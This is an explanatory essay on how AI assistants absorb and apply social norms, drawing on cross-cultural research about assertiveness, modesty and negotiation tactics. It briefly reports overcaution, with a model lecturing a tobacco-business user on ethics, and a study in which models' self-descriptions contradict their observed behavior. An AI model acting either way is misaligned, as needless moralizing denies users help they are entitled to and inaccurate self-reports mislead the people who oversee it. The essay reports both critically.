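# Whose social norms define antisocial behavior for an AI assistant used worldwide

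## How an assistant comes to apply social norms

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests written in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People in most countries now use the same handful of assistants, and they often ask for help in dealing with other people, such as writing a complaint to a landlord, replying to a rude colleague or choosing an opening offer for a used car. To answer, the assistant has to treat some conduct as acceptable and some as pushy, boastful or unfair, and societies differ on which is which. Critics often suspect that assistants follow American or Western European norms, but the evidence is mixed.

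### Norms and the conduct they condemn

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave in a situation, which members back with approval or disapproval. In everyday speech, "the norm" can also mean whatever most people do. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) called what most people do the descriptive norm, and what most people approve or disapprove of the injunctive norm. In one experiment, they put handbills under the windshield wipers of cars in a hospital garage that had no trash cans. When they had scattered litter on the floor beforehand, 41 percent of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11 percent when they had cleaned it. When an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in plain view, the figures were 54 percent and 6 percent. The experiment varied the evidence of what people do in the garage,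 while disapproval of littering presumably stayed the same.

Text mixes evidence of what people do with evidence of what people approve of, and anything that learns from text learns from both together. A model could learn from a million résumés that applicants exaggerate without learning whether employers forgive it.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a more exact definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarizes. On her account, people prefer to follow a social norm provided that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think people should. For example, the entry says that nobody would ask for a salary to match their education if they expected pay to follow seniority. People can also misread their own group. In a study the entry cites, every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half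 of other landlords would. So a local person's report of the local norm is good evidence but can be wrong.

Antisocial behavior is conduct that people judge to harm others or damage cooperation. Psychologists use the term for violence and aggression, and more loosely for any breach of a society's rules. The looser use does not settle whose rules count. This matters little for an unprovoked assault, but a good deal for the milder conduct that an assistant mostly deals with. Three kinds of such conduct come up often.

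Assertiveness means openly stating one's own needs, opinions or disagreement. American advice literature tends to use the term approvingly. Villanova University's handout *Assertiveness* defines it as "direct and appropriate expression" of feelings, beliefs and opinions, which relies on a local standard of what is appropriate. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, says it is "usually viewed as a healthier communication style". Cross-cultural researchers describe the same trait more neutrally. A scoring guide in *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for comparing models with people's values around the world, puts assertiveness and competitiveness at one end of a seven-point scale and harmony, tradition and belonging at the other, without treating either end as healthier.

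Self-promotion means drawing attention to one's own merits or achievements. Steinmetz, Sezer and Sedikides describe it as tempting but liable to backfire, because people value modesty. To succeed, they say, people have to present themselves in a way that is both favorable and credible. Two societies may therefore agree that boasting is a fault but disagree about what counts as boasting.

Strategic dealing means pursuing one's own interests by bluffing, withholding information, flattering or pressuring others, mainly in bargaining. For example, a seller might hint at another buyer when there is none. People would disagree about whether this is lying or a normal part of selling.

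### Four ways of applying a norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) points out that people who have adopted a norm use it both to guide their own behavior and to judge other people's. An assistant does something similar, whether or not it has opinions. It applies a norm when its output follows the norm, recommends following it, or treats breaking it as a fault.

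Suppose an employee has to write a self-appraisal for her manager. She gives an AI assistant her draft, "The team had a good year and I was glad to contribute," and asks for help.

The assistant first applies social norms in how it speaks to the user. It may tell a user flatly that her draft is weak, or thank her, praise the tone and suggest a small change. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms for how an AI system should treat its user from norms between people. The two can differ, since users may expect more deference from a machine than from a colleague. Asking a model about its manner reveals little about how it behaves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that all 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves. Human ratings of nine of those models were unrelated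 to the self-descriptions, or ran opposite to them, on every trait except wordiness.

An assistant also applies social norms when it gives advice. If it tells a user, "Name your achievements and put figures on them," it is recommending a way to behave toward a manager and assuming that the manager will welcome it.

If the employee asks for a new version, the assistant writes, "I led the migration and cut costs by 12 percent." The draft doesn't state a norm, but the choice of "I led" over "we completed" follows one. Her manager reads the wording as her own.

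Finally, an assistant applies norms in what it criticizes or refuses. It might call her original "self-deprecating", as though modesty were a defect. If she asked it to claim a colleague's work as hers, it might object or decline. Companies worry that assistants will criticize or refuse too much. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's public rules for its models, describes a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model violates the rules if it opens by asking the user to justify the business ethically.

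An assistant can follow social norms well in its own manner but advise users badly about norms between people, or the reverse. Cheng and colleagues wrote 40 test prompts for each norm in an existing collection and had a second model look for violations in the answers. Gemini 2 Flash misled users about norms between people in 22 percent of cases when the prompt did not name the country, and in 16 percent when it did. For norms about the model's own manner, naming the country lowered the rate only from 23 to 22 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far lower rates, between 4 and 7 percent, and naming the country did not lower them. These models are old and no human experts checked the verdicts, so the figures are mainly evidence that manner and advice need to be measured separately.

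The self-appraisal also shows why even a well-informed adviser can struggle to identify the right norm. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) cites research in which East Asian employees rated their own job performance lower than others did, though they performed comparably. If the employee works in Seoul for a Korean manager, the manager may see a modest self-appraisal as good manners and allow for the modesty when judging her work. If her manager is in Chicago, she may miss out on a raise because of the same text. An assistant that knows only that she wrote in English from Korea cannot tell which kind of manager she has. She also may not endorse the norm that would help her career.

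### How training puts norms into a model

Developers build an assistant in stages, and norms can enter at each of them.

In the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. If career guides in the collection advise readers to "own your wins", the model will tend to produce similar advice after the words "tips for a self-appraisal". Nobody has to choose this norm for the model to learn it, and the writers and subjects most common in the documents have the most influence on which norms it learns.

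The developer next trains the model on conversations with example answers. This turns a general text predictor into one that plays the helpful assistant in a dialogue. Whoever writes the examples determines much of the assistant's tone.

The developer or a contractor then pays people, called raters, to compare or score answers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes the usual formats: a yes-or-no verdict, a ranking of several answers, or written comments. The records of which answers raters preferred are called preference data. Raters follow instructions, often under broad headings such as "helpful", "honest" and "harmless", but they still disagree often. According to the paper, OpenAI screened raters for GPT-3 for high agreement with one another and reached 76 percent, while Anthropic's raters agreed 63 percent of the time.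 Such screening makes the data more consistent, but it may also exclude raters with less common norms, such as those who prefer a modest self-appraisal.

Because human judgments are slow and expensive, developers use the preference data to train a reward model, which predicts how the raters would score new answers. Training then adjusts the assistant so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Unless something in the conversation suggests where the user is, the reward model cannot score "I led the migration" higher for a user in Houston than for one in Osaka.

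Developers also write down principles and train assistants toward them, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. The 2024 version, as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, listed "Respect social norms and applicable law" among its objectives, without specifying a society. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranked instructions by authority, with guidelines at the bottom. Users can override guidelines implicitly, through context or background cues. Apart from legal compliance, local adaptation could change only the guidelines. In principle, then, signs that the employee's office values modesty could be enough to change the tone of her draft.

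On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is care, which includes "following relevant social and professional norms" and comes with a new default on the subject, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model still has to judge which norms are relevant, and it does so using whatever it absorbed at the earlier stages of training. In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI described defaults as the assistant's "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference, and conceded that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

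### Terms for comparing societies

Researchers who compare societies rely on two contrasts. The first is between individualist and collectivist societies. People in individualist societies tend to see themselves as separate persons with their own goals, and expect one another to state and pursue those goals. People in collectivist societies tend to define themselves through family, firm or other groups, and expect one another to give weight to harmony and obligation. The second contrast is between tight societies, where norms are strong and people punish departures from them, and loose societies, where norms are weaker and people tolerate more. The first contrast concerns what the norms ask for and the second how strictly people enforce them, so a society could in principle be both individualist and tight, and harshly punish an employee who failed to speak up for herself.

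All four words describe averages over populations, and a country average does not describe an individual. Suppose 60 percent of employees in one country and 40 percent in another approve of a confident self-appraisal. That difference is large by the standards of survey research, but an assistant that assumed every user held their country's majority view would be wrong about two in five users in both countries. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) argue in *From annotation to reasoning* that a claim about a population needs different evidence from a claim about an individual speaker, and they doubt that national labels suffice for either.

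### Three claims inside one hypothesis

The complaint that assistants impose Western norms bundles together three claims:

- The recruitment claim: companies draw the raters who shape their assistants from a narrow range of people.
- The resemblance claim: when nobody names a country or culture, the norms that an assistant applies resemble those of one culture, in most versions the American or a broader Western one.
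- The influence claim: using the assistant moves people elsewhere toward that culture's norms.

Critics often treat evidence about one source of an assistant's norms as if it established the rest. Lodoen and Orchard report that half of OpenAI's crowd workers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and that Anthropic's were largely white. Both pools are narrow, but OpenAI's was not mainly Western. If its models still lean American, the cause may be the training text, the rating instructions, or raters who mark answers as they think an American client would want. A company could also recruit raters in every country and still produce an assistant with American manners, because most of the career advice the assistant learned from was American.

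Researchers usually test resemblance with surveys. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gave language models questions from a survey of national culture, including how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, on a scale from never to always. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used the same approach with a Chinese-made model and added prompts in Chinese. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Testing a Chinese-made model is useful because it changes the developer. If the model's answers were close to American ones, that would support the resemblance claim and make American raters a less likely explanation. Even then, a model's rating on a scale about bosses is only indirect evidence of how it would write a message to a boss.

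Showing that an assistant influences its users requires evidence about those users. An assistant with thoroughly American defaults has little influence on a user who names her country and gets a suitable draft, or who replaces "I led" with "we". A model could also have influence without closely resembling any society overall, if its survey answers match no society in particular but its business letters all follow one American pattern. The most direct evidence so far is a controlled writing study by Agarwal and colleagues with participants in India and the United States. According to Hershcovich and colleagues, AI suggestions shifted the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. This does not show that those participants also came to judge such writing differently, since people may accept a suggestion just to save time.

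## How cultures judge assertiveness, self-promotion and hard bargaining

To tell whether an assistant's judgments resemble those of one culture, researchers need to know how people in different cultures judge the same conduct. Psychologists have used stories and questionnaires to test parts of the common expectation that Westerners speak up for themselves and take credit, while East Asians yield and play down their achievements. They have found a clear difference between China and Canada over taking credit for good deeds. With assertiveness, the issue at stake and the other person involved often matter more than the country. Bargaining is harder to summarize because people may judge the same trick differently depending on who uses it on whom.

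### Assertiveness

For *Situational self-assertion in self–other dilemmas among young adults in five cultures*, Hirai and Lamborn (2026) asked 1,239 university students in the United States, China, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan what they would do when their wishes clashed with someone else's. Two of the four dilemmas were minor disagreements about which television program to watch and whether to have Italian or Japanese food for lunch. In the other two, the other person objected to the student's choice of job or spouse. Each student answered every dilemma twice, once imagining the disagreement with a parent and once with a friend.

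Students rated four possible reactions to each dilemma from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In the marriage story, "Ignore the objection and get married" put the student first, while "Give up getting married" put the other person first. The researchers reversed the ratings of the yielding reactions and averaged all four ratings, so a higher score means more self-assertion.

The American students had the highest overall average, but not by much. The table gives the averages and compares the groups in particular situations.

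| Students in | Overall score | Minor issues | Important issues | With parents | With friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.82 | higher | high | high | high |
| South Korea | 3.73 | no clear difference | high | middle | high |
| Japan | 3.72 | lower | high | high | middle |
| Taiwan | 3.66 | higher | fairly low | middle | middle |
| China | 3.49 | no clear difference | lowest | lowest | lowest |

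Only the Chinese overall average differed reliably from the rest. The American and Japanese averages were a tenth of a point apart on a six-point scale. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the American and Chinese students still overlap enough that a random Chinese student would outscore a random American about three times in ten.

In all five countries, students asserted themselves more over jobs and marriage than over lunch and television. Hirai and Lamborn measured each effect with partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for. The value was 0.463 for the importance of the issue and 0.043 for country. These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because every student faced both kinds of issue but belonged to only one country, which makes the effect of importance easier to detect. Still, an observer would predict a student's likely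 answer better from knowing that the quarrel is about a marriage than from knowing that the student is Japanese.

The Japanese students fit the stereotype when the issue was minor and the other person was a friend, scoring the lowest of the five groups. Over jobs and marriage, they had the highest average, though it was not reliably higher than that of the Koreans or Americans. Hirai and Lamborn attribute the yielding to *enryo*, a Japanese norm of holding back one's own wishes to avoid imposing on others. On their account, people practice it with friends, whose goodwill they have to maintain, and relax it with parents, whose bond they take for granted. The study did not measure *enryo*, but this interpretation fits the scores.

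Korean students were much more assertive with friends than with parents, which Hirai and Lamborn attribute to a Confucian respect for parental authority. Japanese students were, on average, equally assertive with both. American, Chinese and Taiwanese students were more assertive with friends, but the difference was much smaller than among Koreans. Someone who applied Korean norms of deference in Japan would therefore expect too much deference toward parents and too little toward friends.

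Several of the researchers' predictions failed. They had expected Americans to be more assertive overall than all the East Asian groups. They had also expected countries to differ less in how students dealt with friends than in how they dealt with parents, but the differences with friends were at least as large. In all five groups, students found small disagreements harder to handle with friends than with parents, and large ones harder with parents.

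National averages also hide differences between men and women. Men scored higher than women in all four East Asian samples, while the American difference was too small to be reliable. Korean men averaged 3.86, the same as American men, but Korean women averaged 3.66, compared with 3.79 for American women. These differences were small, but so were most of the differences between countries.

The answers are limited evidence about norms. The students predicted their own behavior, and a person can expect to defy a parent while believing that a good child would not. Hirai and Lamborn also point out that choosing a spouse may be a private decision in one country and a family negotiation in another, so the same story may not pose the same dilemma everywhere. All the participants were students, mostly middle-class and from one or two cities per country, and all 147 Americans studied in Milwaukee.

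The questionnaire came from Japan. Hirai had developed the dilemmas in earlier research with Japanese participants, and the researchers wrote the questions in Japanese before having them translated. This reverses the usual problem, in which researchers export an American scale. A score of 3.7 may still not mean the same thing in Yokohama and Milwaukee, and checking that requires separate tests.

Another limit is that the score measures whose wishes the student would put first but hardly anything about manner, which matters especially for an assistant that drafts messages. A student who would explain her feelings to her parents and marry anyway counts as self-assertive, and so does one who would ignore her parents, though many people would call only the second rude. Two societies could agree on when to insist and still disagree about how bluntly to do it.

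Ren and Kuai (2023), in *Sino-India difference in collectivism and its association with cultural heritage concerning argumentation*, tested whether collectivism implies unassertiveness by comparing China and India, which psychologists usually both class as collectivist. The two traits can seem linked because researchers have so often compared East Asia with the West. Ren and Kuai suspected that India's long tradition of public debate among many religions and languages had made open disagreement more respectable there than in China, where Confucian and Taoist teaching both discouraged argument.

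In Ren and Kuai's second study, 187 Chinese and 191 Indian participants rated how well descriptions such as being able to "stand own ground in a heated conflict" fitted them. They then rated people in their country in the same way. Ren and Kuai subtracted the second rating from the first, and the resulting assertiveness score averaged 0.12 in China and 0.43 in India.

They conclude that Indians are more assertive, but the subtraction makes this hard to support. An Indian who gave both herself and her compatriots a 6 would score zero, the same as a Chinese participant who gave both a 3. The scores directly show that Indian participants placed themselves further above their compatriots than Chinese participants did. That could reflect greater assertiveness, a greater readiness to claim a desirable trait, or a lower opinion of compatriots.

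The same study included a more useful measure. Participants rated how much people in their country generally enjoy or avoid arguments, and the researchers subtracted avoidance from enjoyment. The average was 0.10 in India and -0.16 in China. The difference is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it is in the predicted direction, and the ratings concern what people see around them.

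The researchers recruited both convenience samples online. The samples included few people with little education, and the Indian participants answered in English, so they may resemble the English-speaking users of an AI assistant more than they resemble India as a whole. Ren and Kuai did not report assertiveness scores for their American participants, so the study can't show whether Indians are more or less assertive than Americans.

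The comparison weakens the case for inferring people's assertiveness from their collectivism. Ren and Kuai expected that differences in assertiveness and argumentativeness would help explain why their Chinese participants were more collectivist on other measures, such as closeness to family, but neither did. The measures of collectivism were also only weakly related to one another within each country, so a person can be close to family and still enjoy arguing.

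These differences can matter when people from several cultures work together. Ren and Kuai cite US research in which assertiveness helped explain why South Asians reached leadership positions more often than East Asians. An adviser who told Asians in general to speak up more would be giving South Asians advice they needed less than East Asians did.

Other regions also fit poorly on a scale from East to West. Ren and Kuai cite a comparison of Arabs, East Asians and Westerners, which concluded that Arab culture combines independent and interdependent traits, and another work on why collectivist societies in Latin America foster independent selves. Both suggest that people can value group ties and still expect individuals to stand out. Neither would justify assuming that a user in Cairo or Bogotá holds a weaker form of the norms found in Beijing.

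### Self-promotion

The evidence of a cultural difference is stronger for taking credit. In *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling*, Lee, Cameron and colleagues (1997) told four short stories to children aged 7, 9 and 11. In two stories a child deliberately did something good, and in the other two a child deliberately did something bad. When a teacher asked who had done it, the child either told the truth or lied. The participants judged both the deed and the answer. According to tutor2u's *Lee et al. (1997)* (2021), study notes for psychology students, 120 of the participants were Chinese, with equal numbers at each age.

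The stories included both good and bad deeds, which separates attitudes toward lying from attitudes toward credit. Compared with the Canadian children, the Chinese children gave higher ratings to a child who denied a good deed and lower ratings to one who admitted it. When the deed was bad, both groups approved of confessing and disapproved of lying, so the Chinese children were not more lenient about lying in general.

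*Psychological and behavioral stability in a rapid changing society* (Fu and Lee, 2024) reports that Chinese children's views on lying out of modesty to deny a good deed changed greatly with age. The 7-year-olds judged the lie negatively, the 9-year-olds positively on the whole, and the 11-year-olds very positively. Chinese children's approval of truthfully claiming the deed fell with age. Western children disapproved of the lie and approved of the truth at every age. The older Chinese children had apparently learned a rule that the younger ones did not yet apply.

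Among adults the ratings reversed completely. In *Chinese and Canadian Adults' Categorization and Evaluation of Lie- and Truth-Telling*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2001) found that Chinese adults rated denying one's own good deed positively and truthfully admitting it negatively. They also didn't class the denial as a lie, as Canadian adults did. This complicates any appeal to a shared rule of honesty, because two people who both think lying is wrong can disagree about whether denying one's own good deed is a lie.

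Fu and Lee report that in a later study, children from Taiwan, mainland China and Canada agreed about which statements were lies. The children from Taiwan and the mainland still came to approve of lies told out of modesty as they grew older, so their approval did not depend on calling these statements something other than lies.

The Taiwanese sample also helped narrow down why China and Canada differed, since the difference could come from almost anything that separates the two countries, including their politics, wealth or schools. Taiwan has a different political system from the mainland, became rich earlier and, according to Fu and Lee, did not include modesty in early moral education at school. The same pattern in Taiwan therefore makes a shared cultural tradition a more plausible explanation. Heyman and colleagues then compared Japanese children aged 7 to 11 with American children and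 found that the Japanese children also rated modest lies positively.

The pattern also appears in how children behave, not just in what they say about characters in stories. In one experiment, 378 children in China and Canada tidied a teacher's messy office while she was out. When she came back, they could tell her who had done it. Only the Chinese children became more likely with age to falsely deny that they had.

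Moving to another country can change these judgments. Fu and Lee describe a study of Chinese Canadian children in which those born in Canada responded much like white Canadians. Those who had moved there as adolescents responded like children in China, and those who had moved in childhood showed less of this resemblance the younger they had been when they moved. Ancestry alone is a poor guide to how someone will judge a boast. In a study within China, children whose parents were more collectivist approved more of lies told out of modesty, and city children were especially unenthusiastic about truthfully taking credit in public.

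Much of this evidence is old. Lee and colleagues published their first results in 1997. Fu and Lee compared studies published from then to 2016 and argue that the effect has hardly changed, despite China's rapid growth. Most of these studies come from their own research group, so the methods are consistent but there are fewer independent checks. Other studies in the same journal issue reported changes, including a rise in unusual names and in self-interested individualism. Modesty may be an exception, as Fu and Lee believe, but a Chinese manager in 2026 may not think about credit as a Chinese adult did in 2001.

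A recent series of experiments, reported in *When Honesty Meets Modesty* (Ma et al., 2026), complicates this finding. Chinese children and college students chose between two characters who had done equally well on a test. In one version, one character reported the result truthfully and the other exaggerated it, and 99 percent of the children and 88 percent of the adults thought the honest one deserved more praise.

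In the other version, both characters had answered two of four questions correctly while their peers had answered none. One reported their score truthfully, and the other claimed to have got everything wrong. 69 percent of children and 51 percent of adults thought the honest character deserved more praise. 37 percent of adults thought other people would like the honest character more, but with 49 adults this was not reliably different from an even split.

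Participants still judged the honest character warmer and more competent overall and preferred that character's company. They also trusted that character more when the two gave different names for an unfamiliar object. The preference was weaker among participants who recognized that the false answer was the more modest one. Ninety percent of the adults recognized this, compared with 56 percent of the children. A second study with new participants, who had not seen the exaggerating character first, gave largely the same results.

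These results seem to conflict with the earlier findings that Chinese adults approved of the modest lie and disapproved of the truth. They also seem at odds with *Modesty can promote trust* (Ma, Heyman and colleagues, 2019), an earlier set of studies in which 251 Chinese children aged 7 to 11 judged characters who lied out of modesty more trustworthy than immodest ones. The tasks differed, however. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* made participants choose between two people side by side, and suggests that this may make honesty more salient. It also concerned a test score, whereas the classic stories concerned a good deed. Denying that one tidied the classroom keeps a kindness anonymous, but pretending to have failed a test helps nobody and misleads people about one's ability.

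That distinction matters for the self-appraisal in the previous section, because helping a colleague is more like a good deed and a sales figure is more like a test score. Participants in *When Honesty Meets Modesty* mostly wanted the test score to be reported accurately. The paper suggests studying a more realistic form of modesty, in which people acknowledge an achievement truthfully but play down their own part in it. "We cut costs by 12 percent" does this without a false number. Neither the 1997 stories nor the test-score experiments show how a Chinese manager would rate this sentence against "I cut costs by 12 percent".

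People who speak modestly may also still think well of themselves. Xia, Poorthuis and colleagues (2021), in *Young children's overestimation of performance*, asked 101 Chinese and 98 Dutch children aged 4 and 5 to predict how far they could throw a ball and how many pictures they could remember. Both groups overestimated themselves to the same extent, and generally continued to after seeing their results. The children were younger than the age at which children begin to approve of modest lies, so the experiment can't show what older children privately believe. But Xia and colleagues cite research in which Chinese adults described themselves modestly in public while rating themselves well on private or indirect measures. If an assistant treats a modest draft as a sign of low confidence and offers encouragement, it may be correcting a problem the writer doesn't have.

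Western audiences do not necessarily welcome boasting either. In the stories used by Lee and colleagues, the honest child admits to a good deed only when the teacher asks who did it. The Canadian children approved, but they might have judged a child more harshly for announcing the deed unprompted. *No good deed goes unpunished* (Raihani and Power, 2021) reviews several studies in which people who advertised their good deeds risked seeming less generous, because observers suspect such people of acting for the publicity.

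### Hard bargaining

The research on modesty gives little reason to expect that people who approve of modest lies will also accept bluffing in a negotiation. Chinese children condemned lies that hid a bad deed, and Chinese adults strongly preferred an honest test-taker to one who exaggerated. Both of those lies benefited the liar, as inventing a rival buyer benefits a seller, whereas a person who tells a modest lie gives up credit.

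A bluff also takes something from another person, and people may care who that person is. Ren and Kuai tested this by asking participants to imagine a business deal in which they earned 50 percent more than they should have because a partner was honest, or 50 percent less because the partner was dishonest. Participants then decided how much of their own money to spend on rewarding or punishing the partner, who was either a friend or a stranger.

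The researchers measured favoritism toward friends by subtracting each participant's punishment from their reward, for friends and for strangers, and then subtracting the stranger result from the friend result. Suppose someone would spend 10 rewarding an honest friend and 4 punishing a dishonest one, but 6 on each for strangers. The results are 6 for friends and 0 for strangers, so the favoritism score is 6. Someone who treated friends and strangers alike would score 0.

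In the first study, favoritism averaged 3.03 among Chinese participants and 0.68 among Indian participants. In the second, it averaged 2.98 among Chinese, 2.11 among American and 1.32 among Indian participants. The American average was closer to the Chinese average than a simple contrast between individualists and collectivists would suggest, and the difference between them was only borderline statistically significant. The Indian average was the lowest, but not reliably lower than the American one. Individual answers varied widely in every country.

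The combined score does not distinguish between two kinds of favoritism. A participant could score high by rewarding honest friends lavishly or by letting dishonest friends off. These reflect different attitudes to hard dealing, since only the second excuses a friend's cheating. The task also cannot show whether participants would cheat a stranger themselves, because it measures how they respond after a partner has helped or harmed them.

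People may also judge a trick by whom it benefits. *Development of Cultural Perspectives on Verbal Deception in Competitive Contexts* describes a study of 180 Euro-Canadian and 180 Han Chinese children aged 8 to 16 that used stories about lying in competition. The characters made statements that helped or harmed either themselves or their class, school or country. This design suits business bargaining better than stories about a lone child, because a purchasing manager who bluffs a supplier usually does so for an employer. She may think the bluff is selfish if she keeps the savings herself, but loyal if they go to her company.

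In 2013, Rivers and Volkema compared 161 Chinese and 146 Australian adult negotiators on 24 tactics, asking about each one separately. This is important because someone may regard an inflated opening price as routine but a false promise as fraud. If negotiators in one country were more tolerant of inflated prices and those in the other were more tolerant of false promises, an average over all the tactics could make the two groups look identical.

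China and Australia differ in their laws, courts and markets as well as in culture, so comparing only these two countries makes it hard to tell whether culture explains a difference in negotiating tactics. A negotiator who can't rely on a court to enforce a contract, for example, may have good reason to use tactics that others find underhanded. Including Taiwan helped with the same problem in the research on modesty. Triandis and colleagues (2001) used answers from 1,583 people in eight cultures. Having more societies makes it easier to check whether a pattern follows one cultural trait, though eight is still a small number for telling rival explanations apart. The answers are also about 25 years old, and business practice in many countries has changed since.

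In 2015, Yang and colleagues examined how people deal with compatriots and with foreigners. A person who bargains gently at home may be tougher abroad, or more careful there for fear of giving offense. If a survey about whether a tactic is acceptable doesn't specify the other party, participants in different countries may imagine different people. Likewise, a Chinese exporter may want a different kind of letter for a cousin in the trade than for a new customer in Melbourne.

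The motive behind a fair offer is similarly hard to judge. Economists study such offers with two games. In the Dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In the Ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer. Raihani and Power note that people usually offer more in the Ultimatum game, so part of their generosity is a calculation about what the other player will accept. A generous opening offer in a real negotiation may likewise be kindness, strategy or both.

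According to Raihani and Power, people give less credit to helpers who seem to have weighed the costs first. Seeming calculating is especially harmful between friends, who may take offense when someone returns a favor at once, as if settling a bill. People repay strangers faster than friends. But being open about self-interest can help. Companies that give a business reason for their good works tend to get better evaluations than those that stress morality, because they avoid looking hypocritical. Raihani and Power add that the tendency to look for ulterior motives varies across cultures, so the same frank statement of self-interest might reassure one partner and offend another.

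People judge a hard bargainer partly by whose side the bargainer is on. In research that Raihani and Power describe, people valued mercy, loyalty and trustworthiness in others when those traits served their own goals, and judged mercilessness and dishonesty more favorably when they stood to gain from them. A couple selling their house may admire an agent who hints at a second buyer, while the couple buying it may call the same agent a liar, even if all four people share a culture.

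## Which judgments of antisocial conduct are shared

People who disagree about boasting or bluffing may still agree about theft and cruelty. Where everyone condemns the same conduct, an assistant can judge it the same way for every user. Anthropologists once doubted that much conduct was condemned everywhere. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) quotes a 1947 statement by the Executive Board of the American Anthropological Association that what one society holds to be a human right "may be regarded as anti-social by another people". Researchers have since compared societies using interviews, anthropologists' records, surveys and games. They have found wide agreement about what makes conduct bad and which conduct is worse, but less agreement about how bad it has to be before people object.

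### Persistent wrongdoers and shared values

In *Psychiatric labeling in cross-cultural perspective*, the anthropologist Jane Murphy (1976) described words from two distant societies for people who keep wronging others. Yupik speakers in Alaska used *kunlangeta* for someone who knows the rules and breaks them anyway, such as a man who repeatedly lies, cheats, steals and takes sexual advantage of women, and who doesn't go hunting. The Yoruba of Nigeria used *arana kan* for an uncooperative, malicious person who goes his own way regardless of others. Murphy asked a Yupik man what his group would do with a *kunlangeta*. "Somebody would have pushed him off the ice when nobody else was looking," he replied, according to a *New Yorker* article that Saumarez Smith (2022) quotes on his blog.

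The Yoruba word *arankan* and the Inuit word *kunlangeta* both condemn someone who disregards other people's interests. *Abnormality* (2009), an entry in the Corsini Encyclopedia of Psychology, cites Murphy's work as evidence that ideas of abnormality are not entirely relative to culture. But two societies are a small sample, and which conduct counts as disregarding others still depends on local circumstances. In a village that lives on game, a man who refuses to hunt eats what others took risks to catch, while people in Lagos would probably not hold the same refusal against him.

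Even within one country, people can change their minds about who is antisocial. *Concepts, Diagnosis and the History of Medicine* describes how British doctors in the 1950s and 1960s used "psychopathy" for a wide range of supposedly antisocial conditions, including homosexuality, alcoholism and chronic unemployment as well as delinquency. These doctors would presumably have recognized a kunlangeta, but they also applied the label to people who had wronged nobody.

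Curry and colleagues looked for shared values in a larger group of societies. They theorized that morality is a set of solutions to the problems of cooperation that people face everywhere, and so predicted that all societies would approve of seven kinds of conduct: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies from around the world and found 3,460 relevant paragraphs. Two of the researchers read them all for signs of approval or disapproval, and a third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the paragraphs that seemed to contain any.

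Of the 962 judgments the readers recorded, 961 were favorable to the cooperative conduct. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where an anthropologist reported that people admired stealing openly as a show of dominance. In seven other paragraphs about Chuuk, people approved of respecting property.

This is strong evidence that few societies, if any, disapprove of these values, but weaker evidence that every society holds all of them. The readers found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, but approval of dividing disputed resources in only nine. Curry and colleagues attribute much of the variation to gaps in the records and to their narrow definition of fairness, which excluded general praise for sharing. They also counted even a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made approval easy to find.

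Surveys provide some direct evidence of shared judgments about crimes and similar offenses. In a supplement, Curry and colleagues summarize earlier research in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated antisocial offenses. Respondents generally agreed on how far to tolerate each act and how much official punishment it deserved.

People can share values and still disagree about what to do when those values conflict. In a comment published with the Curry study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from the Confucian tradition. Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Both could approve of family loyalty and of respect for property. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies settle such conflicts, though they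 had the impression that some put family before the group and others put the group first.

### Everyday behavior in 90 societies

Most of the conduct that people ask assistants about is milder than theft. The largest survey of judgments about everyday behavior is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) report in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviors (including arguing, bargaining, cursing, flirting and laughing out loud) in 10 situations (including a funeral, a job interview, a library and a party). Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

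The ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. For example, people around the world object to listening to music on headphones at a funeral but not on the street, according to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*. The answers of the students who were asked about asserting themselves against parents and friends also depended more on the issue at stake than on the country.

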